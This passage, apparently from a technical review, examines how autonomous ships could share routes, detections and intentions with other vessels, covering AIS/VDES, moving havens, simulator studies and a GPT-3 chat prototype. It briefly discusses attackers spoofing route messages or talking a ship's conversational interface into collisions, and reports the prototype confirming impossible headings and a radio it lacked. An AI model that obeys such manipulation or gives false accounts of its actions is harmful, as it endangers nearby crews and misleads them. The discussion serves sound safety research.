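D(t) = |p_own(V_own × t) − p_other(V_other × t)|

The ECDIS finds the time at which D, the distance between the ships, is smallest and marks where both ships will be then. This smallest distance is the route-based closest point of approach (CPA). A radar computer does the same calculation with straight lines instead of the planned routes.

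In the crossing, the watchkeeper on the crewed ship could open the autonomous ship's route when the two are 8.5 miles apart. If the autonomous ship's next waypoint is 40 miles to the east, its route crosses the crewed ship's track 6 miles ahead of the crewed ship, and the display predicts a collision there in 30 minutes. Radar gives the same result, so the watchkeeper learns only that the voyage plan contains no turn before then. If the plan instead turns south at a waypoint 3 miles ahead of the autonomous ship, radar would still show a collision course, but the route would show the ships passing port side to port side, 3 miles apart. The broadcast would be the watchkeeper's only evidence of that turn for the next 15 minutes.

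The prediction also depends on which speed the display uses. The ACCSEAS prototype used the planned arrival time at each waypoint, and a pilot who tested it objected that ships rarely keep to their planned speed. Crews hurry to have spare time at the port. If the autonomous ship's plan assumed 11 knots but it was doing 12, the display would show the ships missing each other by more than a third of a mile when they were on course to collide. The STM system instead used the current speed each ship was broadcasting.

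### AIS and the system that may replace it

AIS has little capacity for sending routes. Ships take turns on two shared radio channels, in time slots of 256 bits, and an ordinary position report fits into one slot. A position at the usual AIS precision takes 55 bits, so seven waypoints take 385 and, with the message header, need three slots. If other transmissions spoil one slot in ten at random, a position report gets through 90 per cent of the time, but a route, which needs all three slots, gets through 73 per cent of the time. A ship that broadcasts a route also gets no confirmation that anyone received it. If the ship repeated the route every six minutes, a watchkeeper in the crossing who missed one message would rely on an old plan while the range shrank by 1.7 miles.

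According to Billesø, AIS proved too fragile in earlier tests because of protocol limits and unreliable delivery. ACCSEAS switched to an internet messaging service. In a live demonstration, the ferry *Pride of Hull* and the Humber VTS exchanged routes through it without trouble, though the ship's connection was slow. But an internet service reaches only ships that are online and have signed up to it.

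The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) adds faster data channels to AIS, the fastest of which carries 32 times as many bits per second as AIS does. IALA's *VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) Overview* (2022) is a guide to the system. The radio standard, ITU's *Recommendation M.2092-1* (2022), includes a procedure for giving AIS priority, so heavy data traffic need not crowd out position reports. LISCR, the company that runs the Liberian ship registry, describes the gains in its *MSC 111 Meeting Summary* as higher capacity and better two-way exchange.

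IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)*, adopted on 21 May 2026, allows ships that must now carry AIS to carry either AIS or VDES from 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object by July 2027. The requirement covers ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Either system must automatically send the ship's identity, type, position, course, speed, navigational status and "other safety-related information". The list does not name the planned route. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the Norwegian classification society, stresses that carrying VDES is voluntary. For years, an autonomous ship with VDES will therefore meet ships that have only AIS and cannot receive data sent on its new channels. To reach them, it would have to send its route by AIS as well.

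Ships also need a common format for routes. Manufacturers agreed on one called RTZ, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted in 2015. Its successor is S-421, published as IEC 63173-1 in 2021 and built on S-100, the general framework for digital chart data. The standards retailer Standards.ie lists a companion standard from 2022 for secure transfer between ship and shore.

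### The Humber study

Two other European projects, EfficienSea and MONALISA, tested route exchange on the prototype display before ACCSEAS ran the 2014 simulator study that Porathe cites. Eleven British, Swedish and Danish professionals spent several days at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg sailing scenarios set in and around the Humber estuary. Local pilots and VTS operators had described the situations beforehand, and one scenario came from an AIS recording of a ship breaking the rules of a traffic lane. The study was a usability test, so the researchers collected comments and did not measure how well the participants navigated.

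All nine who answered the closing survey rated the concept good or very good. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the system's acceptability 3.7 on average. One said that after six hours with the system it was annoying not to see other ships' intentions. The respondents thought the system would help most in the open sea and at junctions. For example, a small ship leaving the Baltic for Rotterdam can go through the Sound, the Great Belt or the Kiel Canal, and an officer overtaking it would like to know which side to pass. They agreed that nobody should use the system to avoid a collision at close quarters.

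The researchers report no dangerous behaviour, but the test was small, and they were in the room to help. They changed the interface between rounds after participants complained that the pale green lines all looked alike. The prototype's automatic warnings that two routes came too close were less useful than the developers had hoped. They added the simpler feature that shows the distance when the watchkeeper points at a route.

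An officer on a give-way ship, who had not used the system before, took 50 seconds to add a waypoint and drag it to starboard to show the stand-on ship that he would pass astern. In that time, the two ships in the crossing would get about a quarter of a mile closer, whereas software could make the same change at once.

### Sea trials and the Chalmers and Solent experiment

The first ships with STM equipment were the ferry *Stena Germanica* and two Swedish rescue vessels. On the way from Gothenburg to Kiel, the ferry automatically sent its route to the two vessels and showed theirs on its ECDIS, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sea Traffic Management System Tested on Stena Germanica*. By June 2019 the project had equipped 311 ships, according to the STM Validation Project's *Sea Traffic Management Validation Project Final Report*. In a survey with 165 responses, an average of 75 per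 cent thought the services had increased operational safety. This is weak evidence for route exchange, because the average also covers pilot routes, ice routes and navigational warnings, and the question concerned perceived safety. Officers on the trial ships found the ship-to-ship routes useful, but the project concluded that the way displays present them needed more work.

The project also linked simulators in seven countries, and 512 professional mariners sailed in them with and without the new services. The services helped where ships had time and space to plan ahead. In dense, regulated traffic, the researchers could not demonstrate a gain in safety.

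Meanwhile, the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, told the project team it was worried that officers would start to avoid collisions by looking only at the routes on the ECDIS. Researchers at Chalmers and at Solent University in Southampton tested this for *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (2020). They recruited 24 experienced navigators, 12 at each university, all familiar with the simulators. The navigators sailed six half-hour scenarios in groups of three, each commanding a ship, in calm weather and good visibility. They had a standard ECDIS in some runs and, in others, one that also showed the other ships' next seven waypoints and the rendezvous point. Twelve navigators sailed each scenario in each condition.

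The navigators generally trusted the extra information, and most used it in their decisions. They also broke the COLREGs more often when they had it.

With three ships in a run, twelve navigators make only four runs of each scenario per condition, so a few individuals could have had a large effect. A breach is also not the same as a near miss. Conditions favoured the system, because instructors had entered all the routes properly beforehand and the navigators knew the equipment. At sea, an officer who relied on a route drawn hastily on another ship would run a greater risk.

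### How a route can excuse a breach

An accurate route could plausibly lead a crew to breach the rules by not giving way. If the crossing is mirrored, the autonomous ship approaches from the north-east, steering west. It is on the crewed ship's starboard side, so the crewed ship must give way. But the autonomous ship's broadcast route turns south in 3 miles, after which the ships would pass 3 miles apart.

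The bearing is steady, so there is a risk of collision and the crewed ship should take early and substantial action. Its watchkeeper can see on the chart that the autonomous ship plans to turn, which would remove the risk, and may decide to wait. If the autonomous ship does turn, the watchkeeper has broken Rule 16 without consequence and will be more willing to do so next time. If it doesn't, the watchkeeper finds out at a range of 4.2 miles, with 15 minutes left. Meanwhile, the autonomous ship's software has been tracking a give-way ship that does nothing, and may be preparing to act on its own under Rule 17.

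Porathe's *Deconflicting Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship traffic using Moving Havens* compares broadcasting a route to using a car's turn signal. The signal helps other drivers, but they will expect the car to turn. Drivers learn not to pull out in front of a car just because its indicator is flashing, and watchkeepers would need the same training for broadcast routes. IMO's guidelines on AIS already state that its data supports other means of navigation, such as radar tracking, and doesn't relieve the officer of the duty to comply with the collision rules. A display that always showed the radar CPA beside the route-based one could also help watchkeepers notice when safety depended on a turn that had not happened yet.

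### Announcing a temporary turn

A voyage plan gives the route to the next port. It does not include turns to avoid other ships, because the planner could not know where the ship would meet them. In the crossing, the autonomous ship's voyage plan runs straight east through the point of collision. Its collision avoidance system has planned a 30-degree turn to starboard at 6 miles, but a watchkeeper who has only the voyage plan would expect the ship to continue east.

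The ACCSEAS rules would not trigger an update here, because the 30-degree turn delays the autonomous ship by about 2¼ minutes, far below the ten-minute example threshold, and the active route has not changed. The ship would keep broadcasting the straight line while steering away from it.

The Humber participants felt that a ship did not need to change its broadcast for a small deviation, such as overtaking or giving extra room, because the reason would be obvious. That may be true when an officer turns in a familiar estuary, but it is less true when software makes the turn, perhaps for a third vessel that the watchkeeper has not seen. The participants also supported an easy way to switch off the broadcast, perhaps automatically, for ships that strayed too far from their routes. One pilot argued that "having no data is better than having the wrong data". An autonomous ship that followed this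 advice would stop showing its intentions just as it began to give way.

If a ship sent the detour in place of its voyage plan, a watchkeeper on another ship could not tell whether the first ship was giving way or had changed its destination, and a port that used the route to predict arrivals would receive a new plan after every encounter.

It would be clearer to send both, with the avoidance turn as a separate leg in its own colour. The message would give the time and place of the turn, the new course, the ship it is meant to avoid and the condition for resuming the route. In the crossing, the two approaches would look like this:

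| Minutes left | Range | Voyage plan only | Voyage plan and temporary leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.5 miles | A line running straight east, with a meeting at zero distance | The same line, and a turn to 120° in 9 minutes that gives a CPA of 1.5 miles |
| 21 | 6 miles | No change | The turn is due now |
| 18 | 5 miles | The ship is 0.3 miles south of its line, for no stated reason | The ship is on its temporary leg |

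The watchkeeper still has to hold course and speed, but knows when to look for the turn and can promptly call the ship and the VTS if the ship does not turn.

The software would need to settle on the leg before announcing it. A Humber participant pointed out that an officer may study the other ships' routes, decide how to handle them, and then fail to notice that one has changed. Displays should therefore highlight changes, and autonomous ships should change their routes as rarely as possible. The limits on replanning that make a ship's movements steadier would also reduce changes to the routes it sends.

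This goes further than the designers of route exchange intended. They meant it for long-range planning, and both the Humber participants and the STM project warned against using it at close quarters. The temporary leg is a compromise, since the ship would send it at 8 miles, when the watchkeeper still has time to read it, rather than at 2 miles, when the watchkeeper should be looking out of the window.

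### Agreement between autonomous ships

Autonomous ships could also use route messages to coordinate with each other. Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen (2022) reviewed the research in *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* and found that very few collision avoidance studies considered information exchange between ships. Those that did usually covered only autonomous ships communicating by AIS.

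In *Asynchronous Distributed Collision Avoidance With Intention Consensus for Inland Autonomous Ships*, Tran, Lauvås and colleagues (2025) propose two methods for ships on inland waterways to agree on their intentions without a central controller. A crewed ship could take part only if somebody entered its officer's intentions and kept them up to date. Otherwise, two autonomous ships might agree on a manoeuvre that made no sense to the crewed ship's officer.

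*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* favours sending planned routes and intended deviations by VDES, so that people and software can use them. One reason it gives is that operators ashore often decide on a manoeuvre without contacting nearby ships, whereas crews agree on manoeuvres by radio. It also describes an algorithm for communication between ships that, in simulations, gave unambiguous solutions where the collision rules allowed more than one interpretation.

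Inland shipping may provide the first large test of route sharing. Many vessels on western European waterways now use track pilots, autopilots that follow a stored line, so their intended tracks already exist as data. The Autonomous Ship Conference's *Can ships talk?* (2025) announced a large experiment for the second half of 2025 in which vessels would share these tracks, even between systems from different suppliers. A track pilot's line is more reliable than a seagoing ship's voyage plan because the vessel is steering by it.

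### Moving havens

A route gives positions, but a watchkeeper also needs to know when the ship will reach them. Porathe proposes a "moving haven", an idea borrowed from submarines. Submarines travelling in a group cannot see each other, so each stays inside its own box of water, which moves along a plan that all of them know. On a surface ship's chart, the box would move along the planned route on schedule, unlike a safety zone, which moves with the ship, and the crew would have to keep the ship inside the box.

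The width of the box is the distance the ship may stray to either side of its track, which officers already set when they plan a route. The length is the ship's speed multiplied by the precision of the schedule. At 15 knots, the box is 463 metres long if the schedule is precise to the minute and 15 nautical miles long if it is precise to the hour. If the ship leaves its box, an alarm sounds on the bridge, then elsewhere on board, and finally at the VTS if nobody responds.

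The benefit comes from sharing the boxes. If two ships' boxes would meet, a shore centre could adjust one schedule long before either crew saw the other ship. Suppose it did so for the crossing five hours ahead, when the autonomous ship was 60 miles from the meeting point. For two ships on perpendicular courses at the same speed V, one reaching the crossing point a time Δt after the other,

CPA = V × Δt / √2

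To pass a mile astern, the autonomous ship must arrive 7 minutes later, which it can do by sailing at 11.7 knots instead of 12. Neither ship would need to turn.

The result depends on how well both ships keep to time. If each box is τ minutes long, the autonomous ship may be up to τ/2 early and the crewed ship up to τ/2 late, so the schedule guarantees a distance of only V × (Δt − τ) / √2. That is 0.86 miles with one-minute boxes but practically zero with seven-minute boxes, in which case the ships could collide even if both were on time.

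Staying inside the box demands a lot of a crewed ship. At 12 knots a one-minute box is 370 metres long, and a ship that started in the middle and went a tenth of a knot too fast would leave it after an hour. Billesø notes that holding speed that precisely would require a speed pilot, an autopilot for speed, which only some ferry lines use. Crews would also have to give up the habit of hurrying and then waiting off the port. Porathe imagines ships in congested waters waiting for a free slot, as on a conveyor belt, but calls this very controversial and suggests that it might apply only to very large ships.

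Porathe illustrates the need for such a system with a collision off Peterhead in Scotland in August 2015. The fuel barge *Erin Wood*, with a crew of two, was heading north at 9.5 knots, and the cargo ship *Daroja* was coming up on it at 14.5 knots. The weather was calm and visibility was good. Both watch officers were sitting in chairs that faced away from the other ship, and neither noticed it until *Daroja*'s bow struck the barge. If the ships had shared their schedules, a computer on board or ashore could have raised the alarm.

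Neither officer was looking at the chart, so drawing routes on it would not have helped. The remedy depends entirely on automatic warnings, the part of the ACCSEAS prototype that disappointed its developers. Crews would learn to ignore a system that warned them about every pair of ships passing close together in a busy strait.

The evidence for moving havens is limited. In 2014, engineers displayed a moving haven on two Korean training ships. For safety reasons the ships were not allowed to steer by it, and a photograph of the test shows a ship outside its box and the display glowing red. The test showed that the display worked. Porathe says that simulator studies must come next.

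### A network of lanes

Porathe's other extension is to reduce the number of places where ships meet. *Safety of autonomous shipping* describes how the ACCSEAS project used ships' AIS tracks from 2012 to identify the main traffic flows, then drew a network of separated lanes over the North Sea, from multi-lane "motorways" to minor "by-roads". The project was looking for ways to keep shipping routes open as wind farms spread across the shallow southern and central parts of the sea. The lanes would also help autonomous ships, because most nearby traffic would be going the same way.

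Every crewed ship would have to follow the lanes, even where a direct course was shorter, and exchange its route with a coordinating centre. The network would reduce head-on meetings but concentrate crossings at its junctions. The Dover Strait has had separated lanes since 1967, but the *St. Germain* and the *Artardi* collided there because one ship was trying to cross the lanes. Porathe presents the benefit for autonomous ships as a hypothesis.

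### Stale, careless and false routes

Whether route exchange would have prevented that collision depends on which route the ferry would have broadcast. If the broadcast had shown the captain's detour along the outside of the lanes, the pilot of the *Artardi* would have had no reason to expect the ferry to cross ahead. But if the ferry's ECDIS had held the usual route from Dunkirk to Dover, the broadcast would have reinforced the pilot's mistake.

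The Humber participants considered outdated plans the main danger. They said tankers arrive with good passage plans because inspectors check them thoroughly, but general cargo ships and bulk carriers often have plans that end at the pilot station or continue to the berth through a few haphazard waypoints. On some ships only the second officer maintains the plan, so a change made while that officer is asleep may not go out. One port official pointed out that crews fail to update even the simple AIS status.

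An autonomous ship has an advantage over a crewed one because its software steers by the same plan it broadcasts, so nobody has to remember to keep the two consistent. The software still has to predict what crewed ships will do, and it should treat the routes they broadcast as tentative and check them against radar. It could disregard a route once the ship was outside the route's corridor or had passed a waypoint without turning. The ACCSEAS display gives human users some of this protection by fading a route's line as the message ages, but a wrong route that a ship rebroadcasts every six minutes does not fade.

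Shore centres can catch some errors earlier. During the STM trials, centres compared ships' progress with their routes, and in simulations, VTS operators who had the routes in advance could act sooner. IALA (2025) has published a specification for exchanging routes between ships and VTS, and IALA's *Draft Guideline on Digital Route Exchange within VTS Operations* would have operators check that each route is available, and manage and use the data. A VTS officer who saw a route ending at the pilot station could ask the crew to finish it before other ships relied on it.

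Deliberately false data is harder to deal with. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), on the certification of autonomous ships, notes that AIS depends on other vessels sending accurate data and is open to spoofing, and that navigators therefore combine it with other sensors. Radar can expose a false position within seconds, but it cannot expose a false plan until the ship fails to make a planned turn.

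Suppose someone sent a message during the crossing in the autonomous ship's name, announcing a turn at 2 miles. A watchkeeper who believed it might wait until 7 minutes before the collision. To guard against this, watchkeepers can let an announced plan make them suspicious earlier than usual, but never later. If they would normally act at 3 miles, they should still act at 3 miles.

Digital signatures would help by proving who sent a message. The STM project gave ships digital identities and sent most of its data over a secure network, but ships sent their routes to each other over ordinary AIS, outside that protection. The VDES standard provides for a signature on the bulletin board, the message that tells ships how to share the channels in an area, but a route from another ship would need its own signature. That signature would show only where the route came from, so a carelessly planned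 route could still have a valid one.

### Craft that receive nothing

Sending the planned route does not help small fishing boats and leisure craft, which IMO's carriage rule does not cover. Porathe acknowledges that they would remain outside a system of moving havens. Many larger ships do not see the route either, because an AIS set whose display cannot draw routes does not show the message. Even when the display can draw routes, the watchkeeper may miss the route by never selecting it.

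An autonomous ship cannot know whether another crew has seen the route it sent, so it must give way as clearly as if it had sent nothing. Its software should not make a smaller turn because it has already announced the turn. A vessel traffic service (VTS) officer can help by reading out the planned turn on the local VHF channel, which reaches any skipper with a radio. A kayaker may not have a radio, so the ship's manoeuvre remains the only signal they are certain to receive.

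## Showing what the ship has detected: shared charts, spoken answers and displays on the hull

An autonomous ship can broadcast its route accurately even when that route runs through a trawler its software has not detected. To find out whether the ship has detected them, the trawler's crew would have to check a chart the ship shares of its surroundings, ask the ship, or read a display on its hull.

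### The ship's own picture on a shared chart

The ship's software already combines AIS, radar and camera data into a list of tracks, one for each object it has found, with the object's position, course, speed and estimated type. Porathe proposes showing these tracks on a live chart that other vessels, traffic centres and the coastguard could open through a web portal. In Porathe's mock-up, a user logged on to a ship called *Automat Express* can see that it has picked up the AIS signal of the *Brekkstad* and an unidentified echo on its port quarter. A skipper who finds no symbol at their own position can conclude that the software has missed them.

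That conclusion is safe only if the chart is current. At 12 knots a vessel moves about 60 metres in ten seconds, too little to notice on a chart covering several miles. In a minute it moves 370 metres, far enough for the crews of two fishing boats working close together to take the same symbol for their own. A frozen chart is worse than a blank one, because if the internet link fails just after the software has detected a trawler, the symbol stays on the screen even if the software loses the trawler a minute later. Each symbol should therefore show the time of the last detection and disappear when that time is too old.

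The chart should also show which sensor found each vessel. The *Brekkstad* appears in the mock-up because the autonomous ship received its AIS broadcast, which doesn't prove that the radar or a camera has detected it. The sensor can also indicate which collision rule applies. Porathe suggests that an autonomous ship might recognise fog by comparing radar and camera images, since a vessel that shows on radar but not on camera may be hidden in a fog bank. A watchkeeper who saw their own ship marked "radar only" could reasonably expect the software to apply Rule 19 instead of the crossing rules.

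Porathe's portal would run over the internet, so it would reach only vessels that are online. Sending the same picture by AIS would strain the radio channels. One track takes about 125 bits: 30 for identity, 55 for position, and 40 for course, speed, vessel type, sensor and time. Twenty tracks take 2,500 bits, or at least ten AIS slots. If ten autonomous ships in a strait each repeated the picture every ten seconds, they would use 600 of the 4,500 slots that the two channels offer each minute. Sending each vessel only its own entry would use fewer slots, at one or two per entry. However, the software can address an entry only to a vessel whose AIS identity it knows, so it could not send one to a vessel detected only as an unidentified echo.

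In the crossing, by the time the ships are 6 miles apart, with 21 minutes left, the watchkeeper on the crewed ship needs to know whether the autonomous ship has detected theirs. That is enough time to log on to one ship's portal, but not to check five ships and keep a proper look-out. The crewed ship's ECDIS could do the checking and alert the watchkeeper only if their ship is missing from an autonomous ship's detections. Software that has not detected a cargo ship at 15 miles may be working normally, but at 6 miles it probably isn't, so the ECDIS designer would have to choose a range for the alert.

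Crews may not pay enough attention to even a good display. Porathe notes that people trust what they see through the window more readily than radar images and charts, which they have to rotate mentally to match the view. The container ship *Cosco Busan* hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in heavy fog in 2007 although its radar and satellite positioning were working.

A thief in an unlit boat could also check a public chart to see whether the ship had detected the boat. Over several nights, the thief could work out where the sensors miss small craft. Limiting access to registered ships and authorities would prevent this, but it would shut out the kayakers and skippers whom the software is most likely to miss.

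Porathe presents the chart as an idea and reports no trial of it. The chart may be most useful to a traffic centre, which is always online and watches the same waters all day. If a VTS officer saw a trawler on the centre's own radar where the *Automat Express* had no track, the officer could call the remote operations centre and then warn the trawler by VHF, so the skipper would need only a radio.

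### Asking the ship a question

Crews who are unsure about another ship usually talk to its crew. In their master's thesis at NTNU, *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, industrial design students Hodne and Skåden (2022) tested whether a ship with nobody aboard could answer their questions itself. Ole Andreas Alsos and Porathe supervised the thesis.

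The alternative is to relay every call to an operator ashore, whom researchers expect to supervise up to six ships. If each ship receives a half-minute call every ten minutes, then while the operator answers one, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the other five is also receiving a call. Hodne and Skåden concede that six is only a hypothesis, and that an operator whose ships all sail in one fjord might manage the radio without trouble.

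The students first spent most of a working day on the bridge of a large ferry and most of a shift in a Norwegian traffic centre. The ferry's captains rarely spoke to other ships. They relied first on movement, then on VHF, and used the horn only as a last resort. At least two misunderstandings occurred during the visit to the traffic centre, where they happened daily. A VHF call doesn't identify the caller, so the operators' chart shows only a line towards the transmitter until the caller gives a name.

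Five specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, then commented on the students' sketches. They worked in navigation and communication equipment, sensor fusion, electronic charts, ship automation and human factors. They advised using equipment that ships already have, because a new IMO requirement would take at least six to eight years. One expected autonomous ships to arrive long before VHF disappeared. Another warned that any link between the internet and the bridge would need extra layers of security, and questioned adding messages to ECDIS because communication systems should work independently of one another.

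The resulting design has two versions. On a ship with ECDIS, the watchkeeper clicks on the autonomous ship's symbol and types or speaks a question, and the reply appears as text while a synthetic voice reads it out. The skipper of a small craft calls on VHF, and the autonomous ship responds only when called by name. Only the ECDIS version has a button for reaching the operator ashore if the software's answers make no sense, so the skippers with the least equipment would lack that fallback.

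For the test, Hodne and Skåden built only a simple form of the first version, a web page with a chat window over a still picture of a chart. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, wrote the answers. The students typed the ship's situation and intentions into the model's instructions by hand, along with sample questions and replies, so none of this information came from a radar or collision avoidance system.

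Seven Norwegian ship officers and two VTS operators tried the page on their own computers. The officers' scenario was based on the collision between the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Høj* off Bornholm in December 2021. In it, each officer was aboard the smaller ship when the *Automat Express* turned onto a collision course. The VTS operators had to warn the *Automat Express* about another ship half hidden behind a skerry.

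Eight of the nine participants gained some sense of what the ship was going to do. The page averaged 67.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey. Usability researchers consider that score about average. On individual questions, scored from 0 to 4, participants gave 3.2 for whether most people would learn the system quickly, but only 2 for whether they felt confident using it. Almost all of them doubted the ship's assurances, and several said they would watch the ship closely or call the operator before relying on its messages.

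They had good reason. When one officer mentioned a course of 250 degrees, the speech recognition wrote 2250, and the ship replied that it would steer that course. Another asked for a closest point of approach (CPA) of 0.3 miles, and the ship replied that it would keep 70.3. When asked to change to channel 80, the ship replied that it would, although it had no radio. One officer asked several times why the ship had turned, and each time got much the same reply, that it was avoiding a collision. Only after asking where it was bound did he work out that it had turned because of a bend in its route.

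The prototype also did not establish whether the ship had detected other vessels. One VTS operator thought the ship should confirm that it had seen the vessel he was warning it about. The students' sample replies already included one in which the ship said it was aware of that vessel, so the model could have given this confirmation without any sensor data. A spoken confirmation is useful only if it includes details the listener can check. In the crossing, the autonomous ship could reply that it has detected a northbound vessel doing 12 knots, 6 miles off on its starboard bow, and is about to turn to 120°. The watchkeeper can compare the range and speed with their own instruments, and software that had missed the crewed ship could not supply them.

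It is less clear whether the answer should come as text or speech. The thesis cites an earlier simulator study where four watch officers and five cadets found text instructions less stressful than voice calls because they did not have to respond at once. Most of the nine participants also typed their messages, but they generally preferred talking, and one officer said that people rarely use keyboards on a bridge. The traffic centre's log of AIS text messages for the past week held two, both from fishing boats comparing their catch.

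Text has the strong advantage that it can be translated. An officer who wrote to the ship in Norwegian received a sensible reply in Norwegian. But other vessels nearby can't see a private chat, whereas anyone on the channel can hear a VHF call. The VTS staff valued this because one call could alert several ships to the same danger. Hodne and Skåden therefore propose group messages to all vessels within a chosen area.

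### Should the ship negotiate?

The *Automat Express* answered questions and also accepted instructions. One officer told it to steer 280° and increase to maximum speed. When it agreed, he laughed that he had indirectly told it to crash into him. Another officer was uneasy that the ship changed course for him so readily, because in fog he could not know what else was near it.

Hodne and Skåden nevertheless think negotiation has a place in the system, because crews already negotiate. At the traffic centre, they heard a small fishing vessel and a larger ship settle in half a minute which side to pass on. They also set out the objections. A competitor could talk a ship into detours, an attacker could talk it into a collision, and two vessels could ask for incompatible turns. It is unclear who would be liable if one ship's crew talked another ship's software into a manoeuvre. If an operator had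 to approve every change, the workload the software was supposed to remove would return. If silence counted as approval, operators would tend to stop checking.

Agreements by VHF are risky even between two human officers. The teams on the *Huayang Endeavour* and the *Seafrontier* ended their conversation with different ideas of what they had agreed. In 2018, the crew of the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* mistook the moving tanker *Sola TS* for a stationary platform. They thought a call telling them to alter course concerned another ship, and the frigate and the tanker collided. Two ships can also agree to depart from the COLREGs without the knowledge of a third, whose crew will still expect both to follow the rules.

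The studies cited in the thesis differ on how common communication problems are. One researcher listened to 168 hours of recorded calls between ships and a traffic centre and found that misunderstandings were rare. Another study attributes about a third of accidents involving human error to communication problems. Both findings could be right, because most calls concern routine matters such as clearance to enter port, and a misheard word matters far more when two ships are already close.

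Rule 15 requires the autonomous ship to give way in the crossing, but the other ship's watchkeeper might offer by radio to pass astern of it instead. If the autonomous ship's software misinterprets the offer, both ships may manoeuvre at once and largely cancel each other's efforts. If the software interprets the offer correctly and accepts it, a third ship to the south may still expect the autonomous ship to turn to starboard.

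A narrower form of negotiation would avoid most of this. The ship could explain its plan to anybody, but accept a request only if it increased the safety margin without changing who gives way. If the watchkeeper asked for a CPA of 2 miles instead of 1.5, the collision avoidance system could calculate that this requires a 39° turn at a range of 6 miles, check the water to the south, and either agree or refuse with a reason. The ship would refuse any order to steer a particular course. The language model would relay the request and the answer but would not steer the ship.

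Officers may still find such a ship unhelpful. Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, compared a speaking prototype with a human officer in a ship simulator. The prototype gave coherent answers, but people trusted it less than the officer, partly because it had no connection to an autonomous navigation system and so got some answers wrong. Its speech also lacked human intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate. Boerger (2025), in *AI in marine radio*, reports that the researchers expect an improved version to overcome these obstacles, but will consider it ready for wide use only when it is as safe as a ship with a crew.

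The two sets of results conflict somewhat. In 2022, officers worried that the ship would do whatever they asked, and in the later study, one complaint was that it would not work with them. They seem to want a ship that takes account of them without taking orders from everybody. A ship that gave a reason when it refused a request would come closer to that than either prototype did.

### Better language models on a noisy radio

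Much of the repetition and vagueness in the 2022 test was typical of models from the GPT-3 generation, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current model should be able to identify 2250 degrees as an impossible heading. But it still needs the correct words as input, which are hard to get over VHF radio.

*SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tests how well software can judge the severity of an emergency and extract its details from error-filled transcripts of distress calls. The researchers generated synthetic calls, added simulated VHF noise and ran them through speech recognition software. If speech recognition got three words in ten wrong, with the errors spread evenly across all words, it would transcribe a course of three spoken digits correctly only about 34 per cent of the time. A good language model can often repair a damaged sentence from its context,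 but the context may not show whether the course was 250° or 280°.

Training speech recognisers on maritime speech should help. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025) reports that the general-purpose recogniser Whisper makes errors on maritime messages, particularly in the names of ports and places. The researchers adapted it using recordings of speakers with various South-East Asian accents at a training centre in Singapore.

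Seafarers have long guarded against misunderstandings by repeating messages back to the sender. Fraunhofer CML, a German maritime research centre, uses this routine in NEMO, a system for giving spoken orders on a ship's own bridge. NEMO confirms each order and checks the situation before carrying it out. The same routine would suit radio calls between ships. In the NTNU test, the *Automat Express* repeated the figure of 70.3 miles, which revealed the error, but it announced the manoeuvre in the same sentence instead of waiting for the officer to confirm.

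The voice's missing connection to the ship is easier to fix. *VTS-LLM* (2025) describes a language model for traffic centres that turns an operator's question into a database query, so the facts come from vessel records and the model handles only the wording. An autonomous ship could look up a caller in its list of tracks the same way and, if it found no match, reply that it has detected no vessel at that position. The model scored 90 per cent on formally worded questions, 78 per cent on questions in operational language and 73 per cent on terse commands. Radio talk is closest to the last two, so the ship would often have to ask the caller to repeat a question.

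It would also have to work out who was calling. A merchant ship can give a name that matches its AIS signal. A skipper without AIS can only say something like "the boat on your port bow", which may describe several boats. A direction finder like the one at the traffic centre could narrow the choice.

Several groups are working towards complete systems. Kim and colleagues at Chungnam National University in South Korea combined speech recognition, a language model trained on IMO's standard phrases and a synthetic voice, so that an autonomous ship could talk on VHF. *From Voice to Mutual Understanding* (2025), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes how AI could close the communication gap on VHF between autonomous ships and the people on other vessels and in traffic centres. Standard phrases would make the ship's speech clearer, but the software must also understand callers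 who don't use them. Hodne and Skåden found that their participants varied a good deal in how closely they kept to the approved wording, and that VTS operators kept closest to it.

Trials have moved from simulators to the sea. In September 2025, SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) reported the start of a programme off Plymouth and Portsmouth in which uncrewed craft would talk to crewed and uncrewed vessels. The developer, Marine AI, is backed by the Defence and Security Accelerator, a branch of the British defence ministry, according to The Naval Architect's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* (2025). Defense Advancement's *Project Tests Interoperability Between Uncrewed & Conventional Maritime Platforms* lists the *Patrick Blackett*, the *Excalibur* and Marine AI's *Oceanus12* among the vessels, and says that master mariners will assess the replies.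 None of these announcements gives results. The mariners' assessments would show whether the replies sound right to professionals, but not whether they help watchkeepers make better decisions.

The MASS Code has no specific standard for understanding VHF calls either, The Maritime Executive reported. It therefore does not distinguish software that mishears three words in ten from software that mishears none.

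### Signs on the hull

A kayaker may have neither a screen nor a radio. *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021), another concept paper by Porathe, discusses visual and electronic ways to make an autonomous ship understandable to people on conventional ships, fishing boats and small leisure craft.

NTNU designers have developed signs for small self-driving ferries that share city waterways with rowers and paddlers. According to slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the experimental ferry *milliAmpere2* carries radar, ultrasound, daylight cameras, infrared cameras with a 360-degree view, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors can detect a kayak that has no transmitter.

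Hodne and Skåden reproduce one of the designs, a set of animated signs on an urban ferry that show its status and intention. The displays in the NTNU project mentioned earlier also show what the ferry has detected, which is what a kayaker most needs to know. The virtual-reality trial mentioned in the discussion of mode marking provides evidence of how people read the signs. Virtual reality leaves out glare, rain on the panel and the motion of a kayak, any of which could make a clear sign unreadable.

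Distance sets the first limit on the design. A person with normal eyesight can just read a letter that covers five minutes of arc, so

reading distance ≈ 690 × letter height

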